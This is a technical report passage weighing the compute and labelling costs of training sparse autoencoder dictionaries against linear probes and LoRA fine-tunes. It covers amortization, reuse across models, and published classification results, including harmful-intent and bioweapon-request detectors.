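A practitioner who downloads a public dictionary should enter F as zero. Its makers have already spent the money, and leaving the dictionary unused would not recover it. Economists call this a sunk cost and advise ignoring it in later decisions. Kantamneni and colleagues were in this position, as were Wu and colleagues.

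Setting F to zero favors the SAE, which makes a loss more convincing. An SAE that loses to a probe when its training cost is left out would also lose if that cost were counted, so the omission does not weaken the negative results in those two studies. If the SAE wins with F set to zero, people who already have a dictionary have a reason to use it, but the result doesn't show that anyone should train another.

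One objection to the zero charge is that a free SAE may not suit the task. Smith and colleagues worried that Gemma Scope's SAEs had missed features specific to chat, because they were trained on pretraining text and not on the model's own replies. They tried training new SAEs on chat data and fine-tuning the existing ones. Both approaches improved their probes by about the same amount, so they recommend taking an SAE trained on pretraining data and fine-tuning it on a little chat data. A practitioner who follows this advice has to pay for the fine-tuning, which would cost about $8 if it used a twentieth of the original 8 billion tokens.

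The other objection is that somebody has to train the dictionary. Most models have no public SAEs, and if everyone treats F as zero, nobody asks whether training an SAE was a good use of money.

A laboratory deciding whether to train a sparse autoencoder should count the full cost, because it hasn't spent any of the money yet and could avoid spending it by using probes instead. The full cost includes trial runs, naming features and every other expense that the laboratory would not otherwise have. Even if it saved $14.40 per task, a suite on the scale of Gemma Scope, at about $90,000 in compute, would have to be used for 6,250 tasks to break even.

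Training an SAE also takes time. A commenter under the post by Smith and colleagues, apparently a member of the same team, thought that SAEs might still help researchers form hypotheses about why a model behaves as it does. The commenter was unsure whether SAEs are better at this than techniques that work without full access to the model or don't require "paying a large up-front cost". The comment was addressed to Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, who agreed with most of it. For someone investigating a new model, the relevant baseline may be asking the model questions, which they can do from the day it is released.

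Smith and colleagues suggest accepting somewhat worse SAEs in exchange for a lower F, and the formula shows how much worse they could be. If a laboratory expects 100 tasks, replacing a $155 dictionary with a $1 one saves $1.54 per task. The $1 dictionary is then the better choice if it reduces the value of each task's results by less than $1.54.

Charging the full cost is difficult mainly because a laboratory seldom knows how many tasks it will have. If it charges everything to the first project, it will never train a dictionary, even one that 200 later projects would have used. If it expects 200 projects and gets ten, it will have wasted most of the money.

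Computer scientists call this dilemma the ski-rental problem: a skier who doesn't know how long the season will last must choose between renting skis each day and buying a pair. The skier can limit the loss by renting until buying at the start would have been just as cheap, and then buying. For the laboratory, this means using probes for the first n* tasks and training a dictionary only if more tasks arrive. In the opening section's invented example, a dictionary cost 1,000 units and each detector cost 1 unit with it or 11 without, so the laboratory would spend 1,100 units on 100 probes before spending 1,000 on a dictionary. At that point it would have spent 2,100 units, compared with 1,100 if it had known how many tasks to expect.

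A laboratory that follows the rule never spends more than twice the minimum possible. If the tasks stop before n*, it has spent the minimum. If they continue, it has spent F more than if it had trained the dictionary at the outset, which at most doubles the total because the minimum already includes F. The rule assumes equal quality, though, and a laboratory that wants a dictionary for discovering unexpected concepts may not be able to wait.

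A platform that hosts language models and sells ready-made detectors can recover the cost of a dictionary by charging each customer the amortized cost, which includes an equal share of F. With 100 customers, a $155 dictionary adds $1.55 to each bill. An advantage of this rule is that the people who use the dictionary pay for it.

Each customer's share depends on a forecast of how many customers will come. If only 40 come, the company recovers $62, and raising the charge to $3.88 may drive some of them away. Dividing the cost equally can also turn away customers whom the company could serve at almost no expense. A customer who would gain $1 from the SAE will train a probe rather than pay $1.55, even though the dictionary already exists. The company could avoid this by paying for the dictionary out of its general budget and charging customers only for the costs they add. But it would still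 have to decide, as the laboratory does, whether to train the dictionary at all.

Dividing F by the number of datasets in a benchmark has a similar problem. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* covers 113 datasets, so each one's share of F in the worked example would be $1.37. Kantamneni and colleagues collected that many datasets to make their test broad, so the number doesn't indicate how many detectors a real user would build.

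Research spending matters to a funder choosing between SAE research and other work. Smith and colleagues were referring to this wider cost when they wrote that even several successes "may not be enough to justify the costs of training and R&D". The research can cost far more than the compute. If one researcher costs $300,000 a year, a year of their work costs as much as about 1,900 of the $155 dictionaries, and Gemma Scope's estimated $90,000 of compute would pay for less than four months of it.

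Smith and colleagues think the field's large investment made most sense when researchers hoped that SAEs would transform everything else they wanted to do with interpretability. In the formula, a huge g would have justified a huge F. As that hope faded, Smith and colleagues came to suspect that the field had invested too much. Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the post, said in an exchange that Marks copied into the comments that SAEs "are still underperforming relative to investment from the field".

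The argument against including past research spending is that the money is already spent, as it is for a published dictionary. A funder can only choose where the next grant goes, so it should compare future spending with future benefits. Including research spending can also be unfair to a new method, because nobody counts the decades statisticians spent developing logistic regression in the cost of a linear probe. Smith and colleagues' advice likewise concerns future work. They would put less effort into small improvements in sparsity and reconstruction, and more into understanding why SAEs fail on practical tasks.

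### Charging both sides by the same rules

Training Gemma 2 9B took about 4,000 times as much compute as training the example dictionary. Neither the SAE's total nor the baseline's should include that compute, because both start from the finished model and adding the same amount to both totals doesn't change the difference between them.

The costs no longer cancel when one side of the comparison needs an extra model. Smith and colleagues point out that a team can use an SAE for one model, such as Gemma 2, to look for flaws in data intended for another, since the flaws are in the data. The SAE's cost then includes running Gemma 2 over the dataset, but not training Gemma 2, which would exist anyway.

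The same reasoning applies to the language model that writes a probe's training examples. The probe's cost should include the tokens that this model reads and writes, but not a separate charge for the model's training. The SAE's cost should include the model that names its latents on the same terms. This probably favours public SAEs a little, because a commercial developer presumably sets its token prices to recover some of what it spent on training, whereas Google DeepMind charges nothing for Gemma Scope. The difference hardly matters, because it is less than a hundredth of a cent per example.

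Hyperparameter searches should count for both SAEs and baselines if a new user would have to repeat them. They add little compute to the baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with five kinds of classifier on raw activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks. All five can share one run of the model, so trying them all takes hardly more compute than trying one. The AxBench search over LoRA settings also added little compute per concept when spread over 500 concepts.

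Searching over SAE settings makes training much more expensive. If a team trains six dictionaries at different sparsity levels on one set of activations and keeps the best, it uses 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, which cost about $470. This raises the break-even point against LoRA to between 30,000 and 45,000 concepts, excluding the cost of naming features. A team that uses all six dictionaries can spread the cost over them, and a team that copies settings from a published SAE may not need a search.

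Both sides should also use the method that takes the fewest resources and still works, which researchers can easily miss when they choose the baselines themselves. Marks discusses an example in *All of Sam Marks's Comments + Replies*, from Benchify, a company that generates software tests. Benchify wanted its language model to stop using regular expressions, a compact notation for matching text, because tests that used them were more likely to raise false alarms. A system prompt had failed to do this without side effects, and Karvonen, who worked on the case, used SAE latents to steer the model away from them.

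Commenters asked about rejection sampling, which means discarding any output that contains a regular expression and generating another. Karvonen replied that this was a strong baseline that he and his colleagues had not considered. If a fraction p of outputs contain a regular expression, the model needs an average of 1 / (1 − p) attempts for each acceptable output, which doubles the compute when p is one half.

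On Gemma 2 9B, the extra attempts would take 1.8 × 10¹⁰ operations per accepted token, so a dictionary that made them unnecessary would save as much computation as it required up front after about 6 billion tokens. At p = 0.1, this would take about 55 billion tokens. These are this report's own calculations, and they leave out the engineering work. The steering code ran on a library that one commenter considered too inefficient for commercial use, and Karvonen confirmed that Benchify had not deployed it. F should include the work of adapting a production system to use SAEs.

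Another way to treat both sides alike is to give them the same budget. The $155 that pays for a dictionary would buy 1,550 human labels at 10 cents each, or about 2.6 million generated examples. Comparisons that give the SAE a free dictionary and the baseline only a small training set don't show what the baseline could do with the same money.

Marks and another commenter disagree about how widely this argument applies. Marks thinks most of interpretability's value lies in settings where nobody can collect data that isolates the unwanted behaviour. For example, it may be hard to find cases that distinguish a model that gives its own best answer from one that says what it thinks a person believes. If he is right, no budget for labels will produce a good probe in these settings, c_baseline has no upper limit, and a dictionary that works could justify its training cost on a single task. The other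 commenter did not expect such problems in practice if researchers put as much effort into creating data as they would into interpretability.

### What a comparison should report

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* sets a precedent for reporting one-time and per-use compute separately. It reviews techniques that improve a language model after its main training, such as teaching it to use a tool. For each technique, it gives the one-time compute as a share of pretraining compute, and the increase in compute per use. The one-time compute was always below 10% of pretraining and often below 0.1%. Most techniques did not change the compute per use, but some raised it by as much as 100 times.

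By that measure, training the example dictionary took about 0.03% as much compute as pretraining Gemma 2 9B, well within the usual range for the techniques Epoch AI reviewed. The whole Gemma Scope suite took about 15%, more than any of those techniques, although the suite also covers two other models.

A comparison between an SAE and a task-specific baseline should report the following items. The right-hand column gives each item for the choice between steering with a latent and training a LoRA fine-tune.

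| Item | What to state | Latent against LoRA fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| Up-front cost, F | Collection, fitting, trial runs and naming, each listed separately | $155 for training without trial runs, $21–$446 for naming |
| Per-task cost of the SAE | Set-up and running costs, including labels and staff time | A search of the descriptions, then one added vector per token |
| Per-task cost of the baseline | The same items as for the SAE | 1.1–1.6 cents of training compute, plus 72 examples |
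| Number of tasks | How many the study tested, and how many a user can expect | 500 concepts in AxBench |
| Quality | Results on the same tasks, with both methods tuned | Steering scores for both methods |
| Who pays | Whose decision the comparison is meant to inform | Zero for someone who downloads the SAE, all of F for a laboratory that trains one |

Costs are most useful when reported in physical units, such as FLOPs, tokens, numbers of labels and hours of work, because prices differ too much between users for a single dollar figure to be enough. For example, the number of concepts a small dictionary with named latents must be used for before it pays for itself could be as high as 11,000 for a team that generates its labels, but no more than seven for a team that pays people to write them.

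## How far one dictionary can be reused

Whether a team ever reaches the break-even number depends on what it counts as a task and on how long the dictionary stays usable.

### What counts as another task

A task adds one to n if somebody wants the result, would have to set up the baseline again to get it, and can get it from the dictionary they already have. For a team with a finished harassment detector, building a detector for threats of violence adds a task, but running the harassment detector on another million conversations doesn't, because the team wouldn't train a new probe for that.

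| Example | New set-up for the baseline? | Same dictionary? | Effect on n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 classification datasets at one layer | Yes, for each dataset | Yes | Adds only the classifiers that the user needs |
| 500 concepts from the dictionary's own labels | Yes, for each concept | Yes | Adds only the concepts that the user needs |
| The same concept at another layer | A refit with the same labels | No | None |
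| The same question about the next model version | Yes, though old labels may still serve | Only if it transfers | Counts towards the new model's dictionary |

Each of the 113 datasets used by Kantamneni and colleagues has its own labels and needs its own probe, so someone who wanted all 113 classifiers would have 113 tasks. Few people would want them all. The harassment team, for example, doesn't need the classifier for whether a news headline ran on the front page, or the one for whether the second half of a prompt follows logically from the first.

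Wu and colleagues took their 500 AxBench concepts from the written descriptions of Gemma Scope's latents, so every concept has a latent that supposedly matches it. A user's own list may include concepts with no matching latent. If a team wants 500 concepts and finds usable latents for 200, n is 200, and the team still needs a baseline for the other 300.

Detecting harassment from a second layer's activations is another attempt at the same task, since the team needs only one good detector. Detecting it from a new language model's activations is a new task, because the team has to fit a new probe. But the new task counts as reuse of the old dictionary only if that dictionary also works on the new model.

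### One model, one layer, one site

A latent's direction has one number for each dimension of the activations the SAE was trained on. Gemma 2 9B's activations have 3,584 dimensions and Gemma 3 12B's have 3,840, so a dictionary trained on the older model can't be applied directly to the newer one. Matching dimensions wouldn't be enough, because two separately trained models can represent the same concept with quite different directions.

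A dictionary is also specific to one site, the point within a layer where researchers read the activations. Gemma Scope 2 covers three sites per layer: the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream, which is the running total that both sublayers add to. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* lists four SAEs for each site, one for each combination of two widths and two sparsity levels. The 4-billion-parameter model has 34 layers, so it needs 408 SAEs, and its chat version needs another 408. These counts exclude transcoders and the wider choice of settings at four of the layers.

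Google DeepMind already had a suite of SAEs for Gemma 2, but according to the technical paper, it started the single-layer SAEs for the pretrained Gemma 3 models from random weights. Alibaba likewise trained separate SAEs for its Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. The layer counts and settings in *Qwen-Scope* imply 544 SAEs for seven models, all at a single site. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds another suite for the chat versions of Qwen3, because *Qwen-Scope* covers only the base versions of that family.

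Most users need only a few of these dictionaries. For finding features connected to a behaviour, Google DeepMind recommends residual-stream SAEs from the four layers with the wider choice of settings. Tracing a computation through the whole model, though, requires transcoders at every layer.

A single layer may still suit some tasks badly. A commenter under Kantamneni and colleagues' summary post argued that a model might represent a concept with a few clear features at one layer but not at the layer chosen for the test. This would hurt an SAE probe with only a few latents more than an ordinary probe, which can combine many weak signals. The commenter suggested choosing each method's layer from a range. One person who replied agreed that a fixed layer somewhat favours ordinary probes, but doubted that it made a big difference.

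Choosing a layer is cheap with a probe. One full run of Gemma 2 9B over the 1,024 labelled prompts gives the activations at all 42 layers for about three cents at the assumed GPU price, compared with one cent if the run stops at layer 20. Training a 131,072-latent dictionary at one site in every layer, with a shared run over 8 billion tokens, would cost about $2,800. These figures are original calculations from the formulas above. The commenter's proposal would make the comparison fairer on quality, but it would raise F about 18-fold for anyone who has to train the dictionaries.

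### From a base model to its chat version

Developers usually make a chat model by training a base model further on instructions and conversations. If a dictionary for the base model also works on the chat model, it only has to be trained once.

Researchers usually test whether a base model's SAE works on the chat model by replacing the chat model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, did this with Mistral-7B. The chat model's loss rose from 1.70 to 1.80 with a base-model SAE and to 1.78 with an SAE trained on the chat model. They got similar results on a small Qwen model, but the SAEs did not transfer on the first-generation Gemma 2B, where fine-tuning had changed the weights more than usual. They also had to exclude tokens with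 extremely large activations, which were under 1% of the total.

Later tests mostly gave similar results. Lieberum and colleagues found that base-model SAEs raised the loss of the Gemma 2 9B chat model only slightly more than SAEs trained on that model did. In *Llama Scope* (2024), an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B raised the loss by 0.162 in the base model and by only 0.090 in the chat model. The paper attributes the smaller increase to downstream tasks that are more robust to the SAE's errors, not necessarily to a better fit. *DLM-Scope* tested Dream-7B, a model that generates text by filling in masked words, and found good transfer at all but the deepest of six layers. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* concludes that transfer depends on the model and how its developers fine-tuned it.

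A dictionary can increase the loss only slightly and still lack the concepts a user wants. Lieberum and colleagues found that the base-model SAEs looked worse when judged by how accurately they rebuilt the activations. They speculated that fine-tuning mainly re-weights old features and adds some chat-specific ones that matter little for predicting the next word. A harassment or refusal detector may need those few new features. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that base and chat SAEs gave similar losses on Gemma 2, but the chat SAEs reconstructed the direction for refusing a request more accurately. Their cosine similarity was 0.98, against 0.86 for the base SAEs (1 is a perfect match).

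Smith and colleagues tested the effect on an actual task, detecting harmful intent. The chat SAEs in the original Gemma Scope release were trained on the chat model's activations, but the text was pretraining data formatted as user prompts. Training new SAEs on chat data and fine-tuning the old ones helped about equally, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to a linear probe, which was almost perfect on this task.

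Smith and colleagues also varied how they fine-tuned the SAEs. They started from base-model SAEs or from chat SAEs, reset some latents to make room for new concepts, and added the probes' own training prompts to the data. None of these changes consistently affected the probes, although they acknowledge that their test may have been too noisy to show an effect.

Another of their measurements suggests that the choice of latents is only part of the problem. On new kinds of prompt, a linear probe on the original SAE's reconstruction scored 0.048 lower than one on the raw activations. After fine-tuning, the difference was 0.039, so most of the useful information that the SAE had discarded was still missing.

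### Fine-tuning as a second up-front cost

A team that adapts a free dictionary to chat should count the fine-tuning cost as a separate F and divide it only among the tasks that need the adapted version. Kissane and colleagues took an SAE trained on 800 million tokens, fine-tuned it on 5 million more, and got reconstructions about as good as those of a chat SAE trained from scratch. By the earlier formulas, fine-tuning the example dictionary on 5 million tokens would cost about ten cents, compared with the $8 estimated for 400 million.

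Ten cents is probably too low for a harassment detector. Kissane and colleagues fine-tuned on ordinary text, mainly to fix how the SAE reconstructed unusually large activations, and they did not check whether the latents were still interpretable. Karvonen also warns against judging a dictionary by its loss alone. His short fine-tune on 25 million tokens of a single model's data reduced the loss caused by SAE reconstructions by 20% to 50%, but it improved some task scores and lowered others.

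Fine-tuning can also make the old descriptions of the latents wrong. Describing all 131,072 latents again would cost $21 to $446, more than the fine-tuning. A team that chooses its latents with labelled examples rather than descriptions has to repeat the selection on the adapted dictionary.

For Gemma 3, Google DeepMind has already done the training needed to adapt its base-model SAEs to the chat models. According to the technical paper, it started from the base-model SAEs and trained them further on replies generated by the chat models. Every base-model SAE has a chat counterpart made this way.

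### How widely people have reused public dictionaries

A public dictionary can reach a high n even if each user has only a few tasks, because all users' tasks count toward n. Google DeepMind says the first Gemma Scope enabled research on hallucination, on secrets that a model knows but doesn't reveal, and on training safer models. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) used Gemma Scope's base-model SAEs on the Gemma 2 2B chat model to study how to remove hazardous biological knowledge. The reconstruction added almost the same loss in the base model (0.863) as in the chat model (0.886).

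SAE suites stay in use for years. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, tests 44 published SAEs, including some from Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's collection for GPT-2. But counting every paper that uses a suite would overstate n, because a study of how well SAEs work would not exist without SAEs and so does not save anyone from training a probe. There is a stronger case for counting research on refusal or unlearning, since researchers would want to study those subjects with other tools if they had no dictionary.

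Smith and colleagues suggest that a team could use a Gemma 2 SAE to look for flaws in data meant for a larger model, though they did not test this on a second model. If it works, a dictionary could remain useful for inspecting data long after its own model is out of date.

### What survives a change of model

A dictionary can remain usable after some changes to the model, such as pruning, which sets some weights to zero to make the model smaller or faster. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), an official SAE for Gemma 3 1B left 1.1% of the variance in the original model's activations unexplained. After a pruning method called Wanda removed half the weights, the figure was 2.4%. Removing the smallest weights instead raised it to 7.7%. The paper concludes that dictionaries can be kept after moderate pruning with Wanda, though it bases this on reconstruction, not detection.

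Moving a dictionary to a separately trained model is harder. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted a map between the residual streams of a small model A and a larger model B from the same family. The map multiplies an activation vector by a matrix and adds an offset. They fitted one map in each direction, so that an activation h from B could pass down into A's space, through A's SAE, and back up:

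h → A's space → SAE → B's space

Both maps are linear apart from the offsets, so they can be folded into the SAE's weights to give an SAE that works directly on B's activations. Without further training, a transfer from Gemma 2 2B to 9B raised the unexplained share of the variance from 0.21 to 0.42. This is partly because A has fewer dimensions than B, so the transferred directions cannot cover all of B's space.

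The transferred SAE was more useful as a starting point for training. On two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 160 million parameters, Chen and colleagues reached high reconstruction accuracy with 30% to 50% fewer operations than training from scratch. The same saving would reduce the example dictionary's cost from $155 to between $78 and $109. But Chen and colleagues tested models of different sizes within one family, not successive generations such as Gemma 2 and Gemma 3.

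Stitching also helps the baselines. A probe trained on the smaller Pythia model worked about as well on activations mapped from the larger model as a probe trained on the larger model itself. Steering vectors for changing the language of a reply transferred from Gemma 2 2B to 9B well for some languages and badly for others. Transferring an SAE with less compute therefore doesn't necessarily reduce the number of tasks it must be used for before its total compute matches that of the baselines.

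Another approach is to train one dictionary on two models at once. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studies crosscoders, which learn a shared set of concepts for a base model and its fine-tuned version. Crosscoders help researchers find out what fine-tuning changed, but researchers can only train one once both models exist, so this approach doesn't let them reuse an old dictionary.

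Replacing a dictionary can also undo work on individual latents. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compares the attribution graphs of SAEs trained identically except for their random starting values. These graphs map how latents influence one another and the model's output. Matching latents one to one between two SAEs reproduced only 22% of a graph, by the paper's measure. Building each latent from a combination of up to 32 others raised this to 57%. A team that trains a new dictionary should therefore expect to choose and check many of its latents again.

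### A model with a short life

Google DeepMind released its suite of dictionaries for Gemma 3 on 19 December 2025. *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* (Chou and Chang, 2026) introduced the next generation of models 104 days later, on 2 April 2026. Researchers can keep studying Gemma 3, but a company that always moves its product to the newest model would have had little more than three months to use the dictionaries.

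If a team starts r new tasks a month, keeps a model for T months and needs L months to prepare the dictionary, the number of tasks is at most

n = r × (T − L)

Suppose the harassment team adds two detectors a month and saves $14.40 on human labels for each. Its dictionary costs $176 including naming, the low end of the earlier range, and is ready immediately, so L is zero.

| Months before replacement | New detectors | Labelling cost saved | Net result |
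|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | $86 | −$90 |
| 6 | 12 | $173 | −$3 |
| 12 | 24 | $346 | +$170 |
| 24 | 48 | $691 | +$515 |

If the dictionary takes a month to prepare and the model lasts six months, there is time for only ten detectors, and the loss grows from $3 to $32.

The team also has to rebuild its existing detectors for each new model, but these add almost nothing to the dictionary's savings. A harassing conversation is still harassing when a different model processes it, so the team can reuse its labels and refit the probe for about a cent. The team would have to label new answers for the detector of wrong answers to factual questions, because a new model makes different mistakes, and a dictionary could save it money again there.

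The team would do much better if the new version is only a fine-tune of the old model and the dictionary transfers. Fine-tuning the SAE for $8 and naming its latents again for $21 would pay for itself after about two new detectors, which would take this team a month.

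## Results on classification tasks

An SAE probe takes at least as much compute as an ordinary probe. For classification, training an SAE is therefore worth the compute only if it produces more accurate detectors, or equally accurate ones from fewer labelled examples.

### Adding SAE probes to the available methods

Kantamneni and colleagues looked for both kinds of gain on 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. The tasks include detecting spam texts, detecting hate speech in posts, and identifying whether a named athlete plays basketball. The prompts range from 5 to 1,024 tokens, and the test sets average 1,945 examples. All the main results use activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the layer where ordinary probes did best.

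They trained five kinds of baseline on the raw activations and tried ten settings of each:

- logistic regression
- PCA regression, which first compresses the activations to their main directions of variation
- k-nearest neighbours, which gives a new example the label of the training examples most like it
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a multilayer perceptron, which is a small neural network

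The SAE probes were logistic regressions on 16 or 128 latents, from Gemma Scope dictionaries of three widths.

Kantamneni and colleagues call their test the "quiver of arrows". Each method is an arrow, and the test measures whether adding SAE probes to the quiver helps someone who must choose a method before seeing the test data. It has four steps for each dataset:

1. Train the baselines and score each one on validation examples held back from training.
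2. Pick the baseline with the highest validation AUROC and record its AUROC on the test examples.
3. Add the SAE probes, pick the method with the highest validation AUROC again, and record its test AUROC.
4. Subtract the first test score from the second.

Adding SAE probes to the methods a team chooses from can lower its test score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the harassment team's best baseline scores 0.94 on validation and 0.93 on the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.95 on validation but 0.91 on the test. The team picks the SAE probe for its higher validation score and ends up with a test score 0.02 lower than the baseline's.

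In standard conditions, with plenty of training examples and balanced classes, this procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUROC fell slightly. The team would have used the same baseline on the other 99 datasets with or without SAE probes as an option, so the fall came entirely from a net loss on those 14.

The SAE probes gave no average gain, even with F set to zero. On tasks like these, reusing a dictionary any number of times would not make up for the compute used to train it.

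The test may be biased against SAEs because, as Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge, entering several SAE probes gives more chances for one of them to get a lucky validation score. But the best SAE probe also lost to the best baseline in a direct comparison. Kantamneni and colleagues also made two choices that favoured SAEs. They used test scores to decide which dictionaries to enter, and they broke ties in favour of the SAE probe.

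The result also held on Llama 3.1 8B with a Llama Scope dictionary, although SAE probes did clearly better on a few datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues also tested eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 on the smaller Gemma 2 2B, and found no statistically significant improvement from the newer ones.

### Few examples, wrong labels and shifted data

Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAE probes to lose when training data are plentiful, but they hoped for a win in harder conditions.

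| Condition | What they varied | Comparison | Average result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver of arrows | No gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Quiver of arrows | No gain |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No gain |
| Shifted data | 8 datasets with altered test prompts | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

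The last two comparisons compare the methods directly because the quiver test needs validation data that resemble the test data. In one, flipped labels make the validation scores unreliable, and in the other, the test prompts have shifted, so the validation scores are no longer relevant.

Individual latents can generalize poorly to the shifted prompts. One latent detects the phrase "living room" in English almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the prompts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64, because it doesn't respond to the French phrase at all. They also asked OpenAI's o1 model to rank latents by relevance, and removed the ones that looked irrelevant. This raised the AUROC by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another, much less than the shift had lowered it.

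A few months before the paper, its lead authors, Kantamneni and Engels, published a post in which they reported an advantage for SAE probes when many training labels were wrong. In their companion post to the paper, they explain why they changed their minds. They had counted a win whenever an SAE probe had the highest test score. When they chose the method by validation score instead, they could not reliably pick the better one, and they concluded that the earlier wins were probably due to chance.

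Taking the higher of two test scores makes performance appear to improve even when the methods are equally good. If each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation σ, the higher one exceeds the true value by σ/√π on average. With σ = 0.01, adding a second, equally good method appears to raise the AUROC by about 0.006.

### Reading the whole prompt

Most of these probes read only the last token, although the evidence for a label may be anywhere in the prompt. SAE probes look better when they can use every token. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues found this at Anthropic while building a classifier for prompts that seek harmful information about biological weapons (*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, 2024). They max-pooled each latent, taking its highest value over the whole prompt, and fitted a logistic regression to the results.

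Bricken and colleagues had their clearest success on prompts translated into other languages or rewritten in encodings such as base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. The SAE classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 on these prompts and the classifier on raw activations had 0.90, so they ranked a harmful prompt below a harmless one 4% and 10% of the time, respectively. On the one dataset labeled "human", the classifier on raw activations did slightly better. Bricken and colleagues present all of this as preliminary and warn that using latents adds considerable complexity.

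The dictionary used to reach 0.96 was trained mostly on biology data. That probably helped the classifier, but it also means fewer kinds of tasks can share F. A laboratory that screens for bioweapons requests might be willing to pay for a dictionary with only this use if no ordinary probe could do as well.

Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that a better ordinary probe could. Bricken and colleagues had max-pooled the raw activations too, taking the highest value of each dimension separately. Individual dimensions rarely mean anything by themselves, so this discards much of what a probe could use. Kantamneni and colleagues replaced it with an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token:

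score = Σₜ aₜ (xₜ · v), where aₜ = exp(xₜ · q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ · q)

Here xₜ is the activation vector at token t. The vector q picks out the relevant tokens, and v measures the property at those tokens. On Gemma 2 9B, the two vectors together have 7,168 weights, and applying them takes about 14,000 operations per token. A full encoder pass through the 131,072-latent dictionary takes about 65,000 times as many.

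Max-pooling raised the share of datasets on which SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. With attention probes among the baselines, the share fell to 8.7%. The paper describes a random sample of 60 datasets, but its results list 46, and the three percentages correspond exactly to 1, 9 and 4 datasets out of 46. A few of the individual scores show how much the baseline matters:

| Task | Logistic regression, last token | Best of six SAE probes | Attention probe |
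|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Whether a place is in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Happiness in tweets | 0.787 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| True or false, common-sense questions | 0.695 | 0.708 | 0.697 |

Hate speech is the task closest to the harassment detector. On this task, a team that tried only last-token probes would have credited the sparse autoencoder with a gain of 0.066, but an attention probe gains 0.090 without using a sparse autoencoder.

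Bricken and colleagues had suggested attention as a next step. Nobody has shown that attention would close the gap on their translated prompts, because Kantamneni and colleagues did not have access to that dataset.

*Speculative Probing* (2026) gives a more extreme example of the same effect, without an SAE. The task is to detect personal information inserted into long documents. A neural-network probe that reads a single pooled vector was right 72% of the time, while a probe that tracks token positions was right on all 100 test documents. An SAE could look very good or quite useless on this task, depending on which probe it was compared with.

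Other researchers have reported that SAE probes outperform baselines when they pool the latents and reduce each one to on or off. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that the baselines in that comparison read only the last token, and in their own tests the on-or-off step made SAE probes worse. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, argues that pooling alone does not explain the disagreement, and that the positive and negative results need not contradict each other, since the studies also differ in their latents, classifiers and baselines.

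### Picking the winning tasks in advance

SAE probes perform best on some datasets, but a team can limit its SAE to those datasets only if it can identify them in advance.

The possible gains from SAE probes are small. The best of six SAE probes beats the best of three baselines on only eight of the 46 datasets, even with the winner chosen after the results were known. The largest lead is 0.011, on the common-sense questions.

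Validation data can seldom detect a lead of that size. With 1,024 labelled examples, Kantamneni and colleagues kept a fifth for validation, or about 205. By a standard formula, an AUROC near 0.9 measured on 205 balanced examples has a standard error of about 0.02. Reducing the error to 0.005 would take roughly 4,100 validation examples, which cost $410 at 10 cents each, more than the $155 dictionary. (These are original calculations. Scoring both probes on the same examples cancels part of the error, so a team might need fewer.)

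The difficulty is worst with only a handful of training examples, which is where SAEs seemed most promising. Many methods get a perfect validation score at these sizes, so validation scores can't be used to choose between them. The tie-breaking rule was the main reason SAE probes were often selected.

A latent that already matches the concept might be a better clue to whether an SAE probe will help. Smith and colleagues read the results of Kantamneni and colleagues as showing that SAE probes do better on simple datasets with one highly relevant latent. But ordinary probes also tend to do well on these datasets. The best single latent scores 0.999 on "living room", 0.968 on fake news and 0.943 on basketball players, while logistic regression on raw activations scores 1.000, 1.000 and 0.995. The team can conclude from a close match that an SAE probe will work, but not that it will beat a probe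 that costs one cent.

### Harmful requests in new disguises

Smith and colleagues focused on one practically important task, detecting users' harmful intent, and used test prompts that differed from the training prompts in several ways. They expected a probe on a few meaningful latents to perform better on these prompts than a dense probe, which uses every dimension and might fit accidental patterns.

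The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another. Some of the harmful requests included jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get a model to comply, such as an instruction to play a role. Some examples looked harmful but only asked how many words a dangerous request contained. The 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from other datasets and used different jailbreaks. They also included new kinds of harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a text in capital letters.

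A linear probe on layer 20 of the Gemma 2 9B chat model had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the new prompts. A probe on a single SAE latent could not fit even the training data. With about 20 latents, SAE probes fitted the training data and did nearly perfectly on similar prompts, but clearly worse on the new ones. These SAEs had already benefited from fine-tuning on chat data.

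The linear probe's AUROC was within 0.001 of a perfect score, so no SAE could have improved on it enough to justify much of its training compute on this test. This is good evidence that a team should start with a linear probe, but weaker evidence about tasks on which linear probes fail.

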